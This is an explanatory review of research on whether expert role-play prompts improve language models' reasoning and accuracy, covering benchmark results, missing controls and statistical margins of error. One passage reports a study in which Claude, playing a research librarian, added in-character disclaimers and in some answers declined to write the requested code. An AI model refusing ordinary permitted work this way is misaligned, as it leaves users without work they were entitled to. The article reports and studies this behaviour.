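# Does Prompting Language Models to Role-Play Experts Improve Their Reasoning?

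## What is expert role-play prompting, and why was it expected to help?

Expert role-play prompting means telling a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as if it were a specialist. The instruction, which researchers call a persona prompt, may name an occupation, a famous person or a panel of advisers. People write persona prompts for amusement or to control tone, among other reasons, but a common reason is the hope that the answers will be better reasoned and more often right.

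Role prompting is older than ChatGPT. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) got GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate French phrases into English by writing that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate them flawlessly. The practice spread once ChatGPT had a mass audience. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that offered "Act as a" plus a role as a template. Early papers reported large gains, and the companies that sell models recommended the technique. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used to tell customers that a role brings "enhanced accuracy" in complex work such as legal analysis. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, makes a smaller claim, that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and neither version includes measurements.

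### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and computes the probability that each possible token comes next, written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

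*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this loop can produce a chatbot. The operator precedes the user's words with a hidden passage that introduces a dialogue and describes the character who will answer. The model then writes what such a character would plausibly say next. The modern form of that passage is the system prompt, which sets how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its version a developer message, gives it priority over anything the user types, and advises developers to open it with a section headed "Identity". A persona prompt can go in the system prompt or in the user's message.

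Developers build these models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of human writing. In post-training, developers reward responses they like and penalise those they do not, which turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, illustrate it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" at once and then generates a justification. A reasoning system first goes through the clues, tries a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and selects the beans. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had explained this sort of difference by noting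 that a model that must give its answer in the first token has only one pass through its network to find it, and anything it writes afterwards can only justify that answer. Writing out the steps first lets the model use intermediate results to reach the answer.

This matters for personas because a role might help by making a model write more before it answers, not by giving it expertise. A role could easily have this effect in older models, where users had to ask for the reasoning steps. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in several of the newest Claude models, and its length adjusts to the difficulty of the query.

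### How researchers measure an improvement

Researchers usually test personas on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and measure accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a guide for life scientists, Romanov and Niederer (2025) judge personas mostly by comparing accuracy before and after adding them, as they do for chain of thought.

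"Before" needs care. The proper comparison is the no-persona baseline, meaning the same model answering the same questions with no role assigned. Luz de Araujo and colleagues define the advantage of an expert persona as the gap between the two scores. In symbols, for a persona $p$ and a task $T$,

$$\text{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

where $M$ is the measure of correctness and $\varnothing$ stands for the empty persona. A positive number is a gain. Small positive numbers mean little on small tests, though. The smallest of the 27 tasks in *Principled Personas* is a set of 200 logic puzzles, and a score near 50% on 200 questions carries a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point gain there could easily be luck.

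Benchmark scores also often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because test questions leave out much of what makes real tasks hard. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Open-ended requests such as "advise me on this contract" have no answer key, so researchers ask people to rate the replies or, more cheaply, use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. A judge's score is an opinion, and it can reflect qualities other than correctness.

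### Five forms of the practice

| Form | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| A job title | "You are an expert in physics." |
| A long expert description | "You are a cardiologist with twenty years in a teaching hospital. You consider common causes before rare ones and state how sure you are." |
| A named individual | "You are Richard Feynman. Why does a spinning top stay upright?" |
| Several personas in one reply | "A physician, a statistician and a lawyer discuss this case. Write their discussion, then their joint answer." |
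| Several role-assigned agents | One copy of the model gets "You are a chemist. Answer the question." Another gets "You are a sceptical reviewer. Find the errors in this answer." |

The job title is the easiest form to test because it changes only one sentence of the prompt. Results from long descriptions are harder to interpret. The cardiologist prompt above also describes a working method, which a model could follow without being told it is a cardiologist. Similarly, a sample prompt from OpenAI opens with "You are a world class web developer", then tells the model to write a grading rubric, keep it hidden and revise the website until it meets the top standard in every category. Any improvement in the website may come entirely from those instructions.

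A named-expert persona replaces the occupation with a real person. Reynolds and McDonell saw it as a form of compression: putting a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand brings in a set of views and assumptions that might otherwise take paragraphs to describe. They also sketched an "Expert Generator", a short story in which a machine finds whoever is best qualified to answer and then simulates that person. In their printed example the question is how to align artificial general intelligence with human interests, and the machine picks Elon Musk, to the surprise of a narrator who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. (Imitation is also a pastime, one of six kinds of play that Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, identified in posts about ChatGPT.)

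In a simulated panel, one model produces several personas that contribute to a single answer. Role-assigned agents are separate running copies of a model, each with its own prompt. In a multi-agent debate, these agents answer, read one another's answers and revise over one or more rounds. The literature that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed includes roles that are not professions, such as a devil's advocate and, for a coin-flipping task, a coin.

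Panels and debates generate far more text than one plain answer, and extra text can raise accuracy by itself. Self-consistency is the simplest way to use the same amount of computation without roles. The researcher samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common one. If five debating specialists beat one plain answer but only tie with a vote among five plain answers, then assigning specialisms did not improve accuracy.

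### The argument from author prediction

The best reason to expect gains is that pre-training rewards a model for inferring what sort of author wrote a text. The training text comes from millions of authors who know different things and contradict one another, so a model would predict the rest of a document better if it could tell what sort of author wrote the beginning.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but an article that opens with A-type statements will probably continue with them, so a good predictor has to infer the author's type from the opening lines. Andreas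 trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, and it learned to do this without any information about the authors. Setting the network's internal state to the average for A-type articles made it write mostly as an A-type author would.

The internet resembles this encyclopedia, with physicists and cranks in place of the A and B types. If a model infers the author from the context, describing the author in the context should have the same effect more directly. In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped together in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt added that Pat was a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt instead added that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicts the ball will land first.

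Reynolds and McDonell compare the model to "a superposition of authors", any of whom might continue the text, so the prompt writer has to rule out the unwanted ones. A plain question gives the model no cue about which author to follow. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) makes a similar case for role prompts, arguing that the model already contains characters suited to the task and that the role makes it favour them.

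A weakness of this argument is that it assumes text following a claim of expertise is better than text that doesn't. Real experts rarely introduce themselves that way. Physics papers don't open by saying that their authors are experts in physics, whereas advertisements and forum boasts quite often make such claims. So the words "You are an expert" might lead a model to imitate people who say they are experts, and how often those people are right is an empirical question.

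### The rival expectation: new style, same knowledge

The other view is that a role changes how the model writes and leaves what it knows untouched. There are two grounds for it.

One is post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pre-trained model to an author with a vast cast of characters, and describe post-training as the stage that selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Developers reward the Assistant for being helpful, accurate and thoughtful. The model then answers as this character by default, so an instruction to be competent may repeat what training has already done. GPT-3 in 2021 had much less post-training, so advice from that period may not apply to current systems.

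The second reason is that a character cannot know more than its author. Marks and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of models as character simulators, themselves point out that a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. With no way to look things up, it names France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion. Asking the model to play a football historian would not give it the missing result, though it might well make its answer sound more confident.

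The example of Pat is consistent with both views. When the prompt described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model had Pat guess wrongly, then corrected the mistake and explained air resistance. The model could already produce the right physics, and the description of Pat determined who stated it. This makes it plausible that a role can hide knowledge. The disagreement is about whether a role can also bring out knowledge that a plain question leaves unused.

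An experiment can distinguish between the two expectations by comparing a matched persona, whose stated expertise fits the question, with a mismatched one. Suppose a model answers the same physics questions with no persona, as a physicist, and as a historian. If naming a skilled author draws out better text, the physicist should score higher than both the historian and the baseline with no persona. If roles change only style, all three should score the same within the margin of error. The physicist and historian might instead both beat the baseline by similar amounts, which would suggest that the gain comes from something they share, such as a longer prompt or a longer answer. Or the historian might score below the baseline while the physicist only matches it, in which case roles can suppress knowledge but have not been shown to add any.

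Luz de Araujo and colleagues test whether accuracy rises as the expert's field gets closer to the subject of the problem. For a geometry problem, they expect a geometry expert to do best, an algebra expert to come next, and an expert in an unrelated field to do worst. They also assign names and favourite colours, which should make no difference to accuracy.

### Three claims that often run together

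Someone who reports that a persona made the answers "better" may mean that they were more accurate, sounded more expert, or resembled what the expert would say. Each claim needs a separate test, and passing one does not show that the answers would pass the others.

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, but a human or model can judge whether a response sounds expert without one. A single score for how expert a response sounds can hide a lot, so *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) rates depth of expertise separately from clarity, while *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares depth of expert content with real-world details that nothing in the task supports.

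Anthropic's older guide shows how easy it is to confuse the first two claims. It compares two reviews of a software contract. The one written without a role calls the agreement standard, while the one written as the General Counsel of a large technology company finds critical issues and advises against signing. The second review reads as more expert, but its prompt also says that the software is for core infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion, so the role is not the only change. The reviews also disagree about the contract's terms. In the first, the customer keeps ownership of its modifications, while in the second, the vendor gets joint ownership of them. The guide shows a placeholder instead of the contract, so readers can't tell which is correct.

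Resembling the expert is also different from being correct, because a faithful imitation can give wrong answers. A faithful imitation of Aristotle would say that heavier bodies fall faster. A model playing Feynman could also answer every physics question correctly without sounding like him. To test resemblance, researchers need a record of what the person said on the question, or the person's own judgement of the imitation.

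## What did the early studies that reported gains measure?

The studies that first reported large gains from expert personas date from 2023 and 2024. Most of their numbers come from models that are now outdated, either GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, or small open models of the same period. The studies still matter because later papers cite them as evidence that roles improve reasoning. They measured a variety of things, and only some of their results compare accuracy with a persona to accuracy with a plain question.

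### A conversation before the question

Some of the largest gains appear in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, by Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023). ("Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples.) Their two-stage method begins with a role-setting prompt. For arithmetic, they tell the model that it is "an excellent math teacher" who always teaches problems correctly, and that the user is one of its students. They send this prompt without a question, sample several replies, and keep the one they consider most representative and most immersed in the role. The reply they kept for arithmetic includes a promise of clear explanations and ends with "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!"

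In the second stage, they put the role-setting prompt and the chosen reply before every question in the dataset, so the model answers in a conversation where it has already taken the teacher role. In their opening example, the model must find the difference in height between Xavier, who is 4 feet tall and grows 3 inches, and Cole, who is 50 inches tall and grows 2 inches. Without a role, GPT-3.5 added 4 feet to 3 inches and got 7 inches. With the teacher role, it converted feet to inches first and got the correct answer, one inch.

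Kong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on twelve datasets, comparing the role prompt with the question alone and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step", a popular way to ask for a chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows whether GPT-3.5 already wrote out its reasoning when given only the question.

| Dataset | Question alone | "Step by step" | Role | Steps unasked? |
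|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 | Yes |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 | Yes |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 | Yes |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | Yes |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 | Yes |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 | Yes |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 | Yes |
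| Date Understanding | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 | Yes |
| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | No |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | No |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | No |

Role-play prompting scored higher than asking the question alone on ten of the twelve datasets and very slightly lower on the two easiest. Prompting the model to think "step by step" scored higher than role-play prompting on GSM8K, Coin Flip and the shuffled-objects dataset.

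The AQuA result needs some caution because 63.8% is the best score from four wordings of the teacher role, all tried on the same 254 questions. The simple prompt "you are a math teacher" scored 57.1%. The last increase, from 61.4% to 63.8%, came when the researchers added the sentence about the wonders of mathematics to the model's reply. That is a difference of six questions, which could easily be due to chance on a test of this size.

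### The role made the model write out its steps

The size of the gain depended mostly on whether GPT-3.5 already wrote out its reasoning, shown in the last column of the table. The role added an average of 3.2 points on the nine datasets where it did, and 41.2 points on the other three.

One example from Last Letter asks for the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" joined together, which gives "sann". Given only the question, GPT-3.5 replied "saznln". With "Let's think step by step" added, it copied out the names and then listed all the letters at once as "s a n n n", with one n too many. Prompted to act as a teacher, it restated the task and, without being asked, wrote "Let's do it step by step", nearly the same phrase that the competing method supplies. It then gave each name a numbered line with its last letter and joined the four letters correctly.

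Once the model has put each letter on its own line, it only has to copy them in order. Kong and colleagues also interpret their results this way, calling role-play an implicit trigger for chain of thought.

The Coin Flip result supports this reading. In this task, the model has to track whether a coin ends up heads. The successful role was "a coin that always clearly knows which side of your head is facing", which raised accuracy from 55.2% to 89.4%. It is hard to see which expert author this prompt could have evoked. For the shuffled objects task, the role was a recorder who "will fully record the whole process" as three people swap their belongings, which is very close to asking directly for the intermediate steps.

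The paper also makes a stronger claim, that a role produces a better chain of thought than "step by step" does. This fits the results on Last Letter, where the role scored 84.2% and "step by step" scored 53.2%. But with self-consistency over ten answers per question, the scores were much closer, at 92.0% and 88.6%. On AQuA, self-consistency shrank the gap from about ten points to three. Voting over ten answers without a role raised AQuA from 53.5% to 61.0%, most of the gain from the role, but required generating ten times as many answers.

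Triggering a chain of thought cannot explain the gains on AQuA and SVAMP, where GPT-3.5 was already writing out its steps. Expertise is the obvious candidate, and Kong and colleagues tested it by changing the role:

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
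| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |

The police officer persona scored the same as the mathematician on SVAMP and within one question of it on AQuA, so most of the benefit came from something that matched and mismatched personas share. Prompt length does not fully explain the benefit, at least on Last Letter, where longer but generic replies scored below the shorter one that mentioned last letters. The clearest effect of a role's stated ability was to lower scores. The careless student and the rookie, whose prompts describe them as making mistakes, did worse than no role at all.

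The size of the gain also depended on the model. The teacher role raised the Last Letter score only from 18.8% to 25.8% with Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, and from 2.2% to 5.2% with the smaller Vicuna-33B.

### Why this gain should shrink

If a role helps by making a model write out its steps, it should help little when the model already does so. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, reran the same twelve datasets with simpler prompts of the form "You are a" plus an occupation that a model had picked for the question. On Last Letter, the persona raised GPT-4's score from 19.8% to 92.8%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 86.4% without a persona and 86.1% with one. GPT-4 was the stronger model on most of the other datasets, so it probably scored low without a persona because it answered these questions immediately, and improved because the persona made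 it write out its steps, which Llama 3 already did.

By mid-2024, even asking a model directly to reason step by step had stopped helping on many tests. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, put 750 hand-checked questions to six models and found that adding "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy by an average of 0%. They noted that the latest models seemed to reason in steps by default. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, the phrase lengthened the average answer from 531 to 931 characters but left accuracy almost unchanged. Their test was not the most favourable one for the phrase, because it included questions from CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, datasets on which the phrase had not helped GPT-3.5 in 2023 either.

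Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, OpenAI told users of its o-series, an earlier family of reasoning models, to avoid the phrase "think step by step". *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that explicit guidance now interferes with the way these models reason by default.

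The mechanism implies that a role helps less when asking for steps helps less, but this prediction needs its own test. Recent reports of large gains do not test it. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that combining a role with a request for steps improved scores by up to 44 points, but all 20 of their models lacked built-in reasoning, and they list the interaction between built-in reasoning and roles as unexplored.

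### Experts compared with other personas

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects. Each prompt ended by asking which answer the model would choose "if you were" a certain persona. The researchers took whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its next token, and checked it against the answer key. Longer answers cannot explain this early result, because the model wrote no reasoning.

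The researchers compared three kinds of expert. For high-school computer science, the task expert was a "high school computer science expert", the domain experts came from other sciences, and the non-domain experts came from fields such as the humanities. The task expert did best in all four broad areas of the benchmark, and domain experts beat non-domain experts. We would expect this order from the author-prediction argument, and it supports that argument better than anything in the role-play results of Kong and colleagues.

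However, the experiment had no condition without a persona. Its "neutral" condition averaged four personas: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. Asking a model how an average person would answer an exam question in computer security may well lower its score. The results therefore can't show whether the expert persona raised scores above what a plain question would have produced or the other personas lowered them. In three of the four subjects Salewski and colleagues show in detail, even experts from unrelated fields beat the neutral personas, which suggests that the neutral personas did some harm. The fourth subject, high-school macroeconomics, was so hard for Vicuna that it scored close to random guessing even as the task expert.

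Other experiments in the same study show more clearly that a persona can make a model perform below its ability. In a game with two slot machines, Vicuna earned less when it played a two-year-old or a four-year-old than when it played someone of 13 or 20. In another test, Vicuna and ChatGPT described types of birds and cars in character, and a separate image-matching model used the descriptions to classify photographs. ChatGPT's descriptions as a two-year-old, in which a Hummer "goes vroom vroom", identified about 4% of the cars correctly, compared with 54.9% for its descriptions as a 20-year-old. An ornithologist's descriptions of birds worked about twice as well as a car mechanic's, and the reverse held for cars. This test again compared personas only with each other, so it supports choosing the ornithologist over the mechanic for birds but doesn't show that either works better than a plain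 request.

### Experts scored by another model

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, compared expert prompts with plain ones, but they had no answer key. They showed GPT-3.5 three examples of instructions paired with expert biographies and had it write a new biography for each of 52,000 instructions. GPT-3.5 then answered each instruction as the expert it had described. GPT-4 judged a random sample of 500 pairs of answers, in shuffled order, and preferred the expert's answer in 48.5% of cases and the plain one in 23%.

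The researchers sensibly deleted openings such as "As a physicist specializing in atomic structure" from the answers, so that the judge would not simply reward a claim of expertise. But the biographies, which GPT-3.5 wrote, did more than assign a role. They in effect gave the model an outline for its answer. The biography for "Describe the structure of an atom" runs to well over a hundred words and lists protons, neutrons, electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer ends with the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, which the plain answer doesn't mention.

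The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Xu and colleagues suggest the extra length may reflect thoroughness, but a judge biased toward longer answers would have produced the same preference. A fixed instruction to imagine being an expert in the field, with no biography, produced answers averaging 109 words. Their published preference figures do not include this prompt, so they cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the biography.

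When Vaugrante and colleagues tried expert prompts on their 750 questions with known answers, accuracy rose by an average of 1%. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). GPT-4's judgment that the expert answers were fuller may still be correct, because a fuller answer does little for accuracy on a question with one correct answer. Larger controlled trials followed.

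### Missing controls in the wider literature

Much of the early work has the same gaps. In October 2024, Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers for "persona" and "role-play". Of 170 results since 2021, only nine explicitly used personas to improve performance on a task. Following citations brought the total to 21, including all three of the 2023 studies described above that reported gains.

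Fifteen of the 21 studies tested only OpenAI models, often listed just as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5" without a version. The missing versions make the results hard to repeat, and testing one company's models leaves open whether personas help other models too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues name three papers that lack a no-persona control, including one by Salewski and colleagues. They also describe an unequal comparison in the evaluation of CAMEL, a 2023 system in which role-assigned agents work on a task together. The evaluation used a stronger model to process the personas' output, so that model may account for part of any advantage.

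## Does an expert persona raise accuracy on questions with checkable answers?

The larger controlled trials have mostly found that an expert persona raises or lowers average accuracy by about a percentage point or less on questions with an answer key. A few trials found much bigger gains and losses, most of which have a plausible explanation other than expertise.

### A professional manual for every question

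*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested a public collection of 503 system prompts, each for a different scientific or engineering profession. The prompts work as manuals for their fields, with a median length of about 2,500 words. They cover how to frame a problem, which tools to use and what a finished analysis must contain. The bioinformatician's prompt opens with "You are an experienced bioinformatician" and later lists what to check when sequencing data fail to line up with the reference genome, such as whether the wrong species was picked. If detailed working advice makes a persona more useful, the effect should appear with these prompts.

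Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, took nine tests of science, medicine and laboratory procedure under five different system prompts. It answered 4,488 questions under all five. A program marked the answers against the key, so an expert-sounding style could not earn credit. Accuracy, averaged over the nine tests, was as follows.

| System prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 72.7 |
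| Only the first sentence of the matched manual | 72.5 |
| A long guide to scientific rigour that mentions no field | 73.0 |
| A full manual from an unrelated profession | 72.4 |
| The full matched manual | 72.1 |

The unrelated manuals, such as an ophthalmologist's manual for hydraulics questions, were about as long as the matched ones. The ophthalmologist's manual did no worse on average than the matched manual.

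The matched manual scored 0.6 points below the plain prompt, with a 95% interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.5 to +0.2. An average gain of even half a point is therefore unlikely for this model and these tests. The clearest loss on a single test, 2.2 points on hard medical questions, may well be luck. Kassis compared the matched manual with four other prompts on nine tests, and about two of these 36 comparisons would look significant by chance. Four did, but none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

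The manuals also made each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, partly because they were sent with every question and partly because the model wrote more. On 280 graduate-level questions that Kassis ran three times, the matched manual raised the typical length of the model's internal reasoning from about 600 tokens to about 1,300. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.4%, a difference easily explained by chance. With GPT-3.5, much of the benefit of a role had come from making the model write out its steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash already reasons before it answers, and roughly doubling the length of that reasoning had no measurable benefit here.

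A technical fault in the trial could easily have looked like a large gain in accuracy. On one test, the provider's service at first returned an error for 27.9% of the questions with the plain prompt, but for only 1.2% with the matched manual. Counting errors as wrong answers would have put the manual 17.6 points ahead. The unrelated manual and the general guide had the same advantage, so it came from something about long prompts, though Kassis could not say what. Kassis retried the failed calls before calculating the accuracy figures above, so they exclude this effect.

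Kassis works for K-Dense, which publishes the manuals, and would presumably have preferred to find a gain, which makes the result somewhat more believable. But the raw logs are private, so outsiders cannot fully check the analysis, and the trial tested only one model on a low reasoning setting.

### Problems that require tools

Kassis also tested the bioinformatician's manual on 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic benchmark. The model works as an agent, running commands to analyse anonymised biological data and using the output to decide what to do next. Over three attempts at each problem, the agent solved 56.7% with the plain prompt and 46.7% with the manual. The interval for the difference runs from −16.7 to −3.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

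Running out of time or tokens is a better explanation. Each attempt ended after 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. The software sent the manual again at every step, so agents with the manual used up their tokens sooner. They hit one of the two limits in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 of 180 for agents with the plain prompt.

In the first round, about 88% of the attempts that finished in time were correct under either prompt. The manual also affected which attempts finished, so the two groups may have finished different problems, and the similar accuracy doesn't prove that the manual left the quality of reasoning unchanged. Still, the ten-point loss seems more likely to come from using a long prompt under a fixed budget than from worse reasoning about biology. Kassis did not test a larger budget.

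### How many questions a fair test needs

Replacing the plain prompt with the matched manual changed about the same share of answers as rerunning an identical prompt. When Kassis reran an identical prompt on the 280 graduate-level questions, about 7% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the full set of 1,193 such questions, switching from the plain prompt to the manual changed 77 answers (6.5%), with 43 going from wrong to right and 34 from right to wrong.

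These changes determine how precise a comparison can be. Suppose both prompts answer the same $n$ questions, and a share $d$ of the answers are right under one prompt and wrong under the other. If the prompts are about equally good, the 95% interval around the measured difference extends on each side by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

GPQA Diamond, a popular benchmark, has 198 graduate-level science questions. If 10% of the answers (about 20) switch between right and wrong, the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.10/198} = 0.044$, or 4.4 percentage points either way. If the persona has no effect, each switch is equally likely to raise or lower the score. At least 14 of the 20 will then favor the persona about 6% of the time, producing a gain of four points or more by chance.

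Testing many personas makes such chance gains almost certain. If 162 personas had no effect on accuracy and their results were independent, about nine would still show a gain that big.

To shrink the margin to one point, the test needs $0.10 \times (1.96/0.01)^2$ questions, or about 3,800. The combined sample in *Scientific Agents* is large enough, but none of its nine individual tests is. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces the noise from rerunning, but it cannot make 198 questions representative of a whole field. In a 2025 trial that Kassis cites, Basil and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from expert personas across six models on GPQA Diamond and part of a larger benchmark. That result is evidence against large gains, but weaker evidence against gains of one or two points.

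### Bigger effects in code and medicine

Some recent trials found differences too large to be noise. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 36.7% of 1,055 programming problems with a neutral prompt. With each of 18 personas defined by demographic traits, it solved between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more. The published test statistics imply that about 11% of results changed between prompts, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the gains are probably real for this model. But since all 18 personas raised the score by similar amounts, the cause is probably something they share. Any persona may help this model with code, or the neutral prompt may have suited it badly.

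In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and registered their main analysis before collecting data. Each model attempted 12 coding tasks five times under each of four prompts. With Claude Opus, a minimalist engineer persona cut the visible output by 30% and a thorough engineer persona increased it, but neither made the code more correct.

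The research librarian persona lowered Claude's average correctness score from 0.92 to 0.67. In 55 of its 60 answers as the librarian, Claude included a disclaimer in character, and in 12 it wrote no code at all, which could account for most of the drop. GPT-5.5 did neither. The researchers looked into the librarian's behaviour only after seeing the data, but the drop agrees with older results in which models playing two-year-olds or careless students performed below their ability. Claude could evidently write the code and sometimes declined to. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit from the engineer personas.

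In medicine, expert personas have both raised and lowered accuracy. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, asked five medical language models to decide whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department (ED). They compared prompts such as "You are an ED physician" with a helpful assistant persona and with no persona. The ED personas raised accuracy by about 20 points on the cases of 1,466 patients who had come to an ED with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke. On 201 milder cases, the same personas often lowered accuracy, by about 10 points.

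This result doesn't require any change in medical knowledge, because the emergency personas also made the models recommend emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. Presumably, most patients with a suspected stroke needed emergency care and most of those with milder complaints did not. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would therefore score very well on the first group and very badly on the second. The researchers similarly describe personas as "behavioral priors", meaning that they tilt a model's decisions in a particular direction. Whether that raises accuracy depends on the mix of patients, so a hospital could not safely assume that a gain measured in the emergency department would hold in a general practice.

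### Which details of a persona matter

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the broadest test of persona attributes. They first decided what a persona ought to do, then defined three measures to check whether it does. One is the expertise advantage, $\text{Adv}(p, T)$, defined earlier, which should not be negative because a relevant expert persona ought to do at least as well as no persona.

Their measure of robustness concerns details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green." For a task $T$ and a set $I$ of such irrelevant personas, it is the worst result in the set:

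$$\text{Rob}(I, T) = \min_{p \in I} \text{Adv}(p, T)$$

A perfectly robust model scores zero. A score of −5 means that one of the names or colours cost the model five points.

Fidelity measures how closely the personas' ranking by accuracy matches the order expected from their descriptions. The researchers calculate it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of personas in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On a geometry problem, for example, a geometry expert should be the most accurate, followed by an algebra expert and then a history expert. If they finish in that order, all three pairs are right and fidelity is 1. If the algebra expert beats the geometry expert and the history expert still comes last, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so fidelity is 1/3. A complete reversal gives −1.

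Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these measures to nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. Some expert personas were the same for a whole task, such as an expert in biology for every biology question. For others, a model read each question and described three experts, each more specialized than the last. For "What do elephants think of humans?", the researchers give the examples of experts in biology, zoology and elephants.

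These results favored personas more than Kassis's did. Llama-3.1-70B did significantly better on ten of 27 tasks with question-specific experts of the middle level of precision (the zoologist), and none of its question-specific experts significantly lowered its score on any task. Across all models and tasks, question-specific experts produced a significant average gain, especially the two more precise kinds. The average gain from using one fixed expert per task was not significant.

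Other models did less well. With the most specialized expert personas, such as the specialist in elephants, Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. For most combinations of model and persona, the most common result was no significant change. Small effects could have gone undetected, because the average task has about 800 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly two points if 10% of answers change.

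A question-specific persona can also contain a hint. "Expert in elastic collisions" names the part of physics to use. In one of the 27 tasks, the model reads a passage that the test's creators altered to contradict real-world facts, and the correct answer is the one in the passage. The researchers' example persona for this task is an expert in using information from text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". A plain prompt could have given that instruction without mentioning an expert. This task is also one of the two that the researchers single out because expert personas helped, or at least did no harm, in every model. On physics and engineering, expert personas did harm or failed to help.

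### Names and favourite colours

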